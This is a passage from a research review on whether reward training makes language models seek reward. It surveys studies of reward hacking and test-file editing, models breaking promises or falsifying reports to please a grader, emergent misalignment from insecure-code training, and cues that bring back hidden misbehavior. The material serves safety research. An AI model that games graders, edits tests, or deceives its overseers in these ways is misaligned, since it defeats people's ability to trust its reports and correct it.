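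The step-by-step solutions to the harder problems were too long to fit. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

At first, reward training made the model better at using single steps. After about 5,000 training iterations, the model entered a phase that Abdulsalam and colleagues call chunking, in which it began to use more compressed steps, such as going straight from *bae* to *a*. By about 12,500 iterations, compressed steps outnumbered single steps, although the pretraining data had contained none. The model also reused the compressed steps it found, so by the end most of them were repeats from earlier in training.

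They compared reward training with a simpler method, training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation improved the model faster at first but soon stopped helping, and it taught the model many invalid shortcuts. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an attempt with an invalid step could still succeed. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including its mistakes. Reward training also uses failed attempts, and makes a step rarer if it is more common in them than in successful ones.

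A second experiment used the language model Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested it on 40 circuits at each of four levels of difficulty, all too long to solve one step at a time. Before reward training, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at the respective levels within 16 attempts, and every success included a valid compressed step. On 7 of 9 circuits it also correctly applied a kind of shortcut it had never needed in training, so it had not merely memorized strings.

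A chunk resembles a skill in a hierarchical policy because it lets the model treat several steps as one, as Dezfouli and Balleine's participants did with pairs of key presses. Nobody gave the model a list of skills or a separate upper level. But a skill in Sutton and colleagues' sense produces a series of actions in response to changing situations, while a compressed step skips the situations in between. An experimenter therefore can't change the outcome's value partway through the routine, which is the test that best identifies a hierarchical policy. Abdulsalam and colleagues also didn't test whether the model chooses a chunk for its expected result or simply uses it when a familiar string appears.

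Yue et al. and Abdulsalam et al. may both be right about the models they studied. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes how often a base model produces a complete solution from how well it performs each component. If the model already produces complete solutions, reward training can amplify them. If it can perform only the components, training has to combine them. If it lacks some components, it usually needs to learn those another way first. In Qu's experiments with three small language models, even a model that performed every component reliably could fail to improve if it never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the components was enough to start learning.

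In two other studies, what reward training could build also depended on the earlier training data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reward training could extend chains of two subproblems to chains of three to five, but only if the worked solutions had included some two-part chains. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that compressed steps emerged only if the pretraining data contained runs of consecutive reductions. When the data contained just as many reductions but more of them stood alone, reward training produced hardly any compressed steps.

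The coding agent's base model can surely open a file, change a value and rerun a test. Whether reward training amplified test-editing or built it depends on how often the base model combined those steps to make a test pass. A drive is harder to study this way, because a grader can check whether an attempt produced the right answer but not whether the model was seeking reward. None of these experiments shows that reward training amplifies or builds reward-seeking.

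### When rewards ignore the answers

Reward training can also change a model in ways that don't show in its answers. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) used a design from animal research to train pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a simple button game. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. Both then learned a new task, and the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers improved more in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 percentage points of expected reward.

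The two copies had practiced different answers, which could explain part of this difference. In a second experiment, Schulz trained both copies on the same prewritten answers with the same number of rewards, and the copy whose rewards depended on its answers again learned faster later. If training strengthened only what a model repeats, as in Miller and colleagues' model of habit, the copies should have ended up alike. However, the experiment did not test whether either copy had come to pursue reward.

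### From insecure code to a bad character

The best training evidence for context-inferred goal pursuit comes from models that learned one kind of bad behavior and then showed many others. In the original experiment, summarized in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Betley and another team trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen model, and training on secure code did not produce it. Training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not appear to produce it either.

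These models learned by copying example answers, not from rewards, but the result still matters for the mixed accounts. A habit of writing insecure code when asked for a program would not make a model give bad medical advice. Marks and colleagues explain the spread from code to advice by noting that someone who writes insecure code is more likely than most people to be malicious.

A calculation shows how much the request matters. Suppose a model starts with 95% of the weight on a careful assistant and 5% on a malicious one. When a user asks for ordinary code, the careful assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time. A single insecure answer then raises the malicious character's share to

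(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 81%

Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, which the careful assistant provides 90% of the time and the malicious assistant 95% of the time. The same answer then leaves the malicious assistant's share at about 5%.

### Asking for the bad behavior

Two groups used this effect to prevent unwanted learning. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added an instruction to the training examples that called for the unwanted trait, then removed it for testing. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

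The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example of insecure code. In tests without this instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but misbehaved much less in other ways. The instruction also reduced misalignment when the examples contained reward hacking, and even when they only expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the instruction, training on such tastes had caused some emergent misalignment, although they are hardly evidence of malice.

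The meaning of the instruction mattered. Tan and colleagues tried an instruction that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention flaws in the code. It did not prevent emergent misalignment, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. In another experiment, they taught a model to associate one name with capital letters and another with Spanish. An instruction that relied on such an association worked only after this training.

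In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings. In one, they changed the training prompts to ask for code that passes the provided tests but fails on other inputs. Models trained with prompts that asked for the unwanted behavior learned less of it, with little loss of ability. Prompts that elicited the behavior more strongly before training worked better.

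In all these experiments, training on the same outputs had different effects depending on the prompt. Context-inferred goal pursuit predicts this, because an answer that a user asked for reveals little about the character who gives it. Neither a fixed habit nor an outcome-sensitive habit explains why the effects spread so widely. Still, most tests of emergent misalignment involve only asking the model questions and judging its replies. A model that praises a dictator displays a bad character but may not be choosing actions for their results, so the evidence that models adopt characters is stronger than the evidence that those characters pursue goals.

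Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction calling for a trait makes the training examples less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. This explanation does not depend on characters, and it also fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts work better when they bring out the trait more strongly before training.

### Cues that bring the misbehavior back

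On the rival reading, inoculation turns the unwanted behavior into a habit cued by the instruction. The instruction appears in every training example, so the model may learn to misbehave only when it is present. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even arbitrary fixed prompts can confine a learned trait to contexts containing those prompts.

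Restoring the instruction brings the behavior back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of bad advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction in every example. The trained models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% of the time with the original one. Some of the increase could be ordinary obedience, since the instruction tells the model to be evil.

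Obedience can't explain other cases. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misbehavior, and Dubiński and colleagues report the same for other harmless instructions that resemble the original in form. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up word as the cue. Sentences that negated the instruction often still produced misaligned answers, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

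Cues can also come to trigger misaligned answers without any inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. It behaved almost perfectly in normal tests, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to format them as Python code. Later training on 10,000 helpful conversations did not reliably remove this kind of trigger.

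Neither reading explains all the results. Tan and colleagues' meaningless string did not confine the misbehavior, though it was as constant a cue as the effective instructions, so the meaning of a prompt matters. But meaning alone can't explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can also bring the misbehavior back. Kwon and colleagues found that a prompt was more likely to bring back misbehavior if it put the model into an internal state like the one in training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.67 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They note that the correlation does not establish a cause.

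The two readings can also be combined, with the cue selecting the character and the character determining the response. A cue such as the Python format elicits the insecure code that went with it in training, and also a range of misconduct that the training examples never contained. This resembles Cushman and Morris's finding that people can choose a goal by habit and then pursue it flexibly, although nobody has shown that these models pursue their characters' goals flexibly.

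It is less clear how far these results apply to reward training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% during production model training. Dubiński and colleagues found that cues generally had less effect when a model learned from its own outputs or from answers that included reasoning, both of which are common in reward training. They still found some misalignment in each case.

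### The same situation with a different goal

A more direct test of routine is to change an agent's goal while keeping everything else in front of it the same. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) did this in text-based household games. An agent holding a dirty cup, for example, should go to the sink if its task is to put away a clean cup, but to the microwave if its task is to heat the cup.

Guo and colleagues first trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to imitate 16,247 steps from successful games. They then built 812 pairs of goals from games the model had not seen. The two goals in each pair shared a state, history and list of available actions, but no action made progress toward both. The model solved a pair only if its top choice was right for each goal. Choosing at random would solve 0.3% of the pairs.

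The starting policy solved 19.5%. In more than half of its errors, it chose an action that would have been right for the other goal in the pair. Guo and colleagues call these habitual errors because the agent followed the familiar situation rather than the goal. Its demonstrations had included many goals but only one for each situation, so the agent could learn what usually comes next while largely ignoring the goal.

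The obvious remedy is to show the agent several goals in the same situation. Guo and colleagues had the agent play training games, stopped the games at selected points and added alternative goals. They tried the available actions in the game, and a larger language model judged from the results which actions helped with each goal. They then trained the agent to rank the helpful actions above the others, especially above mistakes it was inclined to make. For comparison, they trained one version to rank actions only for the original goals and another to imitate the helpful actions for all the goals, without ranking.

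| Further training | Games won in new settings | Goal pairs solved | Choices that suited the other goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Ranking, original goals only | 85.9% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Imitation, varied goals | 84.3% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| Ranking, varied goals | 91.8% | 46.8% | 6.4% |

Training on varied goals more than doubled the share of pairs that the agent solved, whether it learned by imitation or by ranking. Ranking on the original goals alone improved its record in the games by about 25 percentage points but hardly helped it solve pairs. An agent can therefore become much more successful while its choices depend only slightly more on its goal, so good performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of outcome-seeking.

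The starting policy made errors even though it had information about what its actions would do. It often did not use that information to choose. Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to predict an action's result, such as whether an object would end up hot or clean. The classifiers were over 97% accurate even for the original Qwen model, before any training on the games, and even when the same command had different results in different situations.

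Swapping the goal changes which result is worth having, so it works much like a revaluation test. The starting policy largely failed this test, but it improved after training on varied goals, as the account of outcome-sensitive habits predicts. A planner would also solve the pairs, however, and the test does not include an unfamiliar obstacle that could distinguish planning from outcome-sensitive habits.

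The habitual errors may have another explanation. The history in each pair came from a reference run through the game, so the earlier moves may have fit the original goal better than the alternative. An agent that infers its goal partly from its earlier moves would then choose the action for the original goal, just as an agent with a fixed habit would. Testing the same pairs without the history, or with a history that fits both goals equally well, would help distinguish these explanations.

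None of the four versions in the goal-swap test had learned from rewards. Guo and colleagues did compare their method, ranking on varied goals, with a reward-trained version of the same model on overall success. Averaged across task types, the reward-trained version won 70.9% of the unfamiliar games, against 91.1% for their method. They did not report how the reward-trained version handled the goal-swap pairs. Reward training could leave the same habits in place, because it also usually gives each attempt a single goal. Finding out would take a goal-swap test before and after reward training.

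## Tests that change what a model believes about outcomes

An experimenter can change what an agent believes the result of its task is worth, instead of replacing the agent's goal. The easiest way is to state the new fact in the prompt. Researchers who tried this with beliefs about graders found the results hard to trust, and got clearer results by training the beliefs into the model.

### Why a message in the prompt is a weak test

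If the coding agent reads that test results won't count and edits the failing test anyway, it may not believe the message. If it leaves the test alone, it may have recognized an experiment and done what an evaluator would like. The message could also act as a cue to leave the test alone, if similar messages usually came before good behavior in the model's training text. If any of these explanations is right, the result doesn't show how much the agent values passing.

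Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research ran into several of these problems in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They added a note to short Python tasks saying that the grader rewarded one coding style and that another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. Models often ignored the note unless the researchers also instructed them to think about each authority's preferences. When GPT-5.5 read the note in the user's message, its style shifted toward the grader's preference by 19 and 40 percentage points in the two comparisons that involved the grader. After the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden catch, its style shifted away from that preference by 9 and 5 points.

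Some transcripts suggest why. A copy of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training reasoned that double quotes would earn the better score. It then wondered whether the exercise was a test of whether it would side with OpenAI's leadership at the expense of its score, and used single quotes. Such clear cases were rare. More often, the model reasoned at length about the evaluation, and no single consideration clearly determined what it did.

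The prompt method can detect a strong preference. When the researchers instructed models to put one authority above all others, the notes revealed which one. But the method could not rank checkpoints. With the note in the system or developer message, an early o3 checkpoint followed the grader more than a late one did. Højmark and colleagues think this is mainly because the late checkpoint reasoned more often about being tested, and partly because it followed instructions less well in general. They think it less likely that reward-seeking fell during training, because they expected it to rise and found that it did using their other method. That judgment is reasonable but partly circular, since the prompt results are also evidence about whether reward-seeking rose.

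### Training the belief into the model

Their other method is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents written as though some claim were true. The researchers first describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. A language model extracts facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, memos and academic papers. A second set of the same size describes another authority that prefers ordinary for-loops.

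They train one copy of the model on both sets with next-token prediction, as in pretraining. A second copy learns the reverse, that the grader prefers loops and the other authority prefers comprehensions. The documents describe only what the authorities want and never how an AI system behaves, so that the copies have no behavior to imitate. Both copies then do the same tasks with prompts that don't mention the conflict.

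Write f for one behavior and ¬f for its opposite, G for the grader and D for the opposing authority. The measure is

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of attempts in which a copy does f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with the other authority.

In the promise-breaking task, f is breaking a promise. The agent needs a file-editing tool to finish a program, but it can get the necessary access rights only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy has learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other has learned the reverse. For the late o3 checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise in 87% of attempts and the second in 9%, so the gap was

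87 − 9 = 78 percentage points

For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The gap was also small early in training and large late in training on a second task, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting. A rate that starts near 0% or 100% can change little in that direction, and log-odds correct for this. In log-odds, the late gap in the promise task is about 1.90 − (−2.31) = 4.2, and the early gap is about −0.41 − (−1.15) = 0.75.

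Neither set of documents made the models break more promises. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke far fewer than the original had, and the late copy's 87% was close to the original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in the model's reasoning, whichever authority demanded it. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes any effect they share, but we can't use either rate alone to estimate how often the original model would lie. The late checkpoint may have already assumed that its grader rewarded finished tasks, so that only the opposite claim gave it new information.

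### Why the method needs a second authority

In early trials, the researchers changed a model's beliefs about one authority at a time. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it about a fictional European Union law that favored list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to please users might follow a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Giving the grader and the users opposing preferences removes this explanation. The researchers kept the EU law as a control because they expected it to have little influence on how a model writes code.

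To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favored the authority the model had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, favored the grader over users by 81 points. The user-pleasing version was less convincing because it leaned slightly toward the grader on three other groups of tasks. They attribute this to the original model's leaning toward the grader and to weak training of that version. They needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and they warn that finding no gap in a new model could just mean the procedure had failed.

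All three versions learned by imitating selected examples, with no reward training. A large grader gap therefore shows what a model responds to, but not that reward training is the cause. The researchers looked for evidence about the cause by comparing checkpoints from a single o3 training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

### What changed during o3's training

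At each of four checkpoints, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering every pair of authorities, three features of coding style and both directions of belief. They then tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Averaged over these tasks, the grader's influence grew relative to that of every other authority, with an estimated probability of 1.000 that the late gap was larger than the early one. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

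The increase was clear on short Python tasks and in the promise-breaking setting, but in coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was only 0.17. The evidence also comes from one training run of one model.

Later checkpoints reasoned for longer and mentioned the content of the documents more often, which could have inflated the gap. The gap still grew when the researchers compared attempts with reasoning of similar length. It also grew when they kept only attempts that recalled an authority's preference correctly, though on 10 of the 14 kinds of task this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts. Measuring the gap in percentages instead of log-odds did not change the trend.

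When the models mentioned any preference from the documents in their reasoning, it was almost always the grader's. They may have been following the only preference that came to mind, rather than weighing one authority against another. The filter for correct recall doesn't rule this out, because an attempt could pass if the model recalled just one of the two preferences. Training may therefore have made o3 quicker to think of graders while coding, as well as or instead of making it care more about their approval. In one promise-breaking transcript, the late checkpoint did recall both preferences and still sided with the grader, but the researchers chose that transcript as an illustration.

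### Models that had learned to edit tests

Redwood Research supplied two models that closely resemble the coding agent in this report's example. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks that rewarded them only for passing the unit tests, and both had learned to alter the test files. Højmark and colleagues note that such a model might have learned only a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever considering how its work is scored.

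The belief test suggests that these models had learned something broader. On short Python tasks, the grader gap for list comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing authorities, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward hacker, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The smaller change in Kimi fits Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less deeply.

The documents never mentioned editing tests. A habit of changing expected values when a test fails doesn't explain why a model would write its loops differently when the grader rewards a different loop style, so the training had strengthened a more general responsiveness to graders. But these results don't show that test-editing itself depends on what the model believes about the grader. A direct check would use test-editing as the behavior f. One copy of the model would learn that the grader rewards any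 passing run, and another that it compares test files and rejects altered ones. If both copies edited tests equally often, the model would have a test-editing habit that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the grader, alongside a general responsiveness to graders.

### What the gap means for each account

If a fixed habit fully explained the late checkpoint's promise-breaking, there would be no gap between the two copies, because the prompts give both the same cues. The 78-point gap is therefore strong evidence that a fixed habit can't fully explain it, provided the finetuning changed only the intended beliefs. That condition matters because finetuning changes the model's weights, which a strict revaluation test would keep frozen. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated tasks.

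A model with an outcome-sensitive habit would easily pass such a test. A stored rule of doing whatever graders reward takes the grader's preference as its input g, so changing that preference changes the action. The model doesn't need to want approval at the time or work out what approval will bring. If the graders in o3's training rewarded different things, as they probably did, reward training would have favored such a rule, and the gap would have grown during training, as it did.

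The difficulty is that the documents change which action earns the grader's approval without changing the value of that approval. This makes it a contingency test if the outcome is approval, and a revaluation test only if the outcome is something the grader judges, such as a finished task.

The most useful added condition would therefore keep the grader's preference fixed but make its score worthless. The documents could describe sessions where the grader still scores every attempt but the company deletes the scores unread. A model following a stored rule would still do what the grader prefers, while a model that wanted its score to have some effect would stop. The experimenters would have to decide which effect to remove, because deleting the scores might devalue some outcomes a model could want and leave others intact. Redwood Research distinguishes between a model that wants a high reward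 on the current attempt, one that wants training to reinforce each of its actions, and one that wants the company to deploy it.

If the model stopped following the grader, that would be strong evidence against a simple rule of pleasing graders. If it kept following it, the result would be ambiguous, because a model might value approval for its own sake even when nobody uses the score. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that want approval for itself and models that want it as a means to something else, so their gap can't distinguish the two.

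Context-inferred goal pursuit also fits the results, including those from the reward hackers. A programmer who rigs tests to get a pass probably cares about the grader's other criteria too, so training that makes such a character more likely should also make the model adopt the grader's coding style. The versions trained to please one authority show that such a character can produce a large gap. An experimenter could test this account by keeping the trained-in beliefs and varying who the prompt implies is acting, without mentioning graders or rules. If the account is right, the gap should shrink when the character doesn't care about scores. If the model is following a stored rule about graders, the rule should apply whichever character is acting.

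For a hierarchical policy, the gap would arise when the upper level chooses a routine, such as keeping the promise or breaking it. But the copies hold their new beliefs from the start of every task, so the method can't test whether a model finishes a routine after its result has lost its value. Combining the two methods could test this. The documents would describe two graders with meaningless names and opposite preferences, and a log entry partway through the task would name the grader on duty. The prompt wouldn't state a preference that the model might doubt, and the experimenter could choose when the model learns which grader is on duty.

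Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might seek reward in some settings but not others. It might rely on what usually satisfies users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, starting with coding because companies train models heavily on it and because it offers clear signs of what a grader checks. A large gap in coding tasks is only weak evidence about what the coding agent would do in the finance department.

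### How deep a trained-in belief goes

A model can appear to hold a trained-in belief without the belief having all the expected effects. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended this view in debates and under hostile prompts. They then gave the model reward training on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating.

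Inoculation with a prompt that called hacking acceptable largely prevented emergent misalignment, but training on the documents, which conveyed the same idea, did not. After learning to hack, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without either the documents or the prompt. In another experiment, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views did adopt those views after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between hacking and bad character.

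This result doesn't apply directly to the grader gap, because Højmark and colleagues measured behavior right after training on the documents, with no further training. It does suggest more caution about some of the beliefs they tried to instill than others. A model is unlikely to have firm prior views on whether graders like for-loops, but the claim that the grader prefers honesty to finished tasks may contradict what o3 had learned from many graders. The drop to 9% shows that the documents changed o3's behavior, but they may not have replaced the older belief.

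### When the odds change within a conversation

A different kind of contingency test leaves the model to infer the change from the results of its choices. In reversal learning, a standard task in psychology, one of two options is rewarded more often for a while, and then the odds switch. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested three language models on a version in which they chose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 gold coins each time. At first, choosing one planet won 80% of the time and choosing the other won 20%. Later the odds could be equal or reversed. They changed once seven of the model's last ten choices were in line with the current odds, or after 16 trials if that had not happened. The prompt included a notice that the better planet might change several times and a list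 of every previous choice and result.

The models almost always repeated a choice that had just won, but they seldom abandoned one that had just lost. These are the results for the version in which the next set of odds was unpredictable, with human results for reference:

| | Switched after a loss | Trials spent on the old best planet after a reversal | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.8% | 27.4 | 117.6 |
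| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136.1 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137.4 |

Staying after a single loss can be sensible. Consider a planner who is 90% sure that planet E is the 80% planet and otherwise takes it for the 20% planet. One loss on E lowers that confidence to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

so the planner should stay. A second loss lowers it to 36%, and the planner should leave. This could explain some of the models' reluctance to switch, but not DeepSeek's. No set of odds lasted more than 16 trials, so an average of 27 means that DeepSeek often stuck with its old choice through more than one change. Gemini, by contrast, won almost as often as people did despite adapting more slowly, so total winnings are a poor measure of flexibility.

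Wang and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices and found different sources for the same rigidity. DeepSeek seemed to learn almost nothing from losses. Gemini learned about equally from wins and losses in the simpler of two learning models, but very consistently chose the planet it rated higher. These fitted models describe the choices and don't directly measure what the networks compute. The language models also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which may have favored quick, habit-like responses, as time pressure does in people.

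### Rules that outlast the facts

Rigidity can also come from a statement in the prompt. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four leading models play rock–paper–scissors and choose between two opponents, Sam and Alex. For the first 40 rounds, choosing the weaker opponent gave a 70% chance of winning. The opponents' strengths were then reversed for the next 40. Some prompts included a rule such as "Sam is not very good at this game", which was true only in the first half.

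With the rule in the prompt, all four models were slow to respond to the change. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were the most rigid, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were more responsive. According to Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, letting the models reason at length had limited effects. Many people also keep following a rule after the facts behind it have changed.

A model that keeps choosing Sam has given a sentence in the prompt more weight than its own recent losses. That is a mistake about the world, and the model may still want to win as much as before. Reward training can't have built a habit of choosing Sam, because the rule was new to the model. A revaluation message in a prompt could have the same weakness, since the model may follow the message as a rule instead of responding to what the outcome is worth.

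### When a reliable tool stops working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applied this kind of test to agents that use software tools. The agents arranged meetings with three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group could change without warning after turns 15, 40 and 65. Ye saved each session before the later changes and continued it in several versions, including one in which nothing changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.82 for staying with the working tools when the second change did not occur and about 0.4 when it did, so the change itself caused most of the model's difficulty in staying with them.

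The score multiplies together the shares of tool calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that always calls one working group and one broken group scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after two changes, even though it completes every task. GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. It kept several options open, which is almost the opposite of a habit. Its average score was 0.14, but it repeated a fixed routine in 9% of the periods after a change, compared with 50% to 66% for the other three models.

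Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models, MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, barely improved. The stronger models could evidently track which tools worked, so their earlier behavior did not come from a fixed inability to do so. But an agent that follows this instruction may be applying a rule about failures without predicting what each tool will do.

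### Rigidity without reward training

Pretraining could explain this kind of persistence without any habit left by reward training. A model that predicts text learns that a list of similar entries usually continues with another similar entry, so a long record of choosing planet E makes E a likely next word, regardless of the reward for choosing it.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories in which one action appeared repeatedly. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when it earned little reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, though it settled too early on the best action it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues attribute the copying to pretraining, because agents trained to imitate demonstrations show a similar bias. As a remedy,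 they trained the models on rewards, which made them explore more and act more often on their own correct reasoning.

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) also reports preliminary evidence that biases in such choice tasks can appear in models without any finetuning or human feedback. The tendency to copy a frequent action resembles the value-free habits that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed for animals, because repetition alone strengthens it. In a language model, this can happen within one conversation, without any change to the weights.

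The coding agent may therefore keep editing tests late in a long session partly because its context is full of its own earlier edits. An experimenter can check this by removing those edits from the history, or replacing them with honest repairs, before the next test fails. To find out what reward training contributed, the experimenter would have to run the same conversation on checkpoints from before and after that training. None of the reversal, rule-following or tool-switching studies did this.

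## Evidence from reasoning traces and activations

Behavior often fits several accounts at once, so researchers also look at how a model arrives at its actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a reasoning trace. Researchers can also record activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each piece of text. They have found thoughts about graders and signs of planning in both kinds of record, but showing that these guide what the model does takes further work.

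### What models write about graders

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, its published report on the model's training and tests, describes training tasks in which the model speculated about a grader, although nothing in the task clearly indicated grading. In one, an early version of the model was scheduling a social media post for a business and listed what "the grader probably checks", including that the post contained a discount code and no hashtags. In another, it had two equally good ways to define a web analytics query and wondered whether the choice mattered to the grader before picking the more readable one.

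The list of checks for the social media post mostly repeats the user's instructions. A model that thought only about the user would have written much the same list, so the grader may have made no difference. A third example is harder to explain this way. The user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be behind and considered how to satisfy the grader, rather than asking the user about the date. Anthropic finds such cases concerning because they imply that the model cared more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding.

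These tasks contained clues, such as a bare computer with only one usable application, or unusually detailed instructions. The clues may have prompted the model to think of a grader, much as a cue triggers a habit, even though the model then reasoned about what the grader would reward. Meinke's model of reward-seeking also combines habit and reasoning. Anthropic saw no clear cases of overt reasoning about graders in the finished Opus 4.8, which also made fewer misleading claims about its own success than earlier models.

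In another trace, the model seems to have considered the grader in making its decision. The trace comes from one of 780 transcripts that Anthropic screened from tests of dangerous capabilities. A version of the model without the usual safeguards faced a biology task with conflicting requirements. It favored the requirement that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader probably couldn't verify the other one. This argument makes sense only if there is a grader, but we can't tell from the trace whether the argument produced the choice or merely justified it.

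### Four readings of the word "reward"

A trace that explicitly mentions reward is still ambiguous. Suppose the coding agent writes a line such as "To get higher reward, I should do X" just before it edits a failing test. Turner, whose 2022 essay disputed that reward training must produce reward-seekers, gives four possible explanations for this kind of line.

The agent may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. This reading fits every account, even a fixed habit, because an agent can comment on a routine while carrying it out. Or the agent may be reproducing a pattern from pretraining text, in which AI systems often reason about reward. If it then acts as the AI systems in those texts would, this is context-inferred goal pursuit. If mentioning reward has no effect on what the agent does next, this reading explains only the mention, not the behavior.

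The agent may also want reward as a means to something else, such as keeping its influence. A general planner would reason this way, and so would the upper level of a hierarchical policy. The remaining possibility is that the agent wants reward for its own sake. This doesn't require planning either, since an agent with an outcome-sensitive habit could produce the same words in its reasoning trace.

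Making the agent choose between a high score and a finished task, as in Turner's strict definition of a reward optimizer, would help narrow this down. But that is a test of behavior, so the trace has only helped researchers decide what to test.

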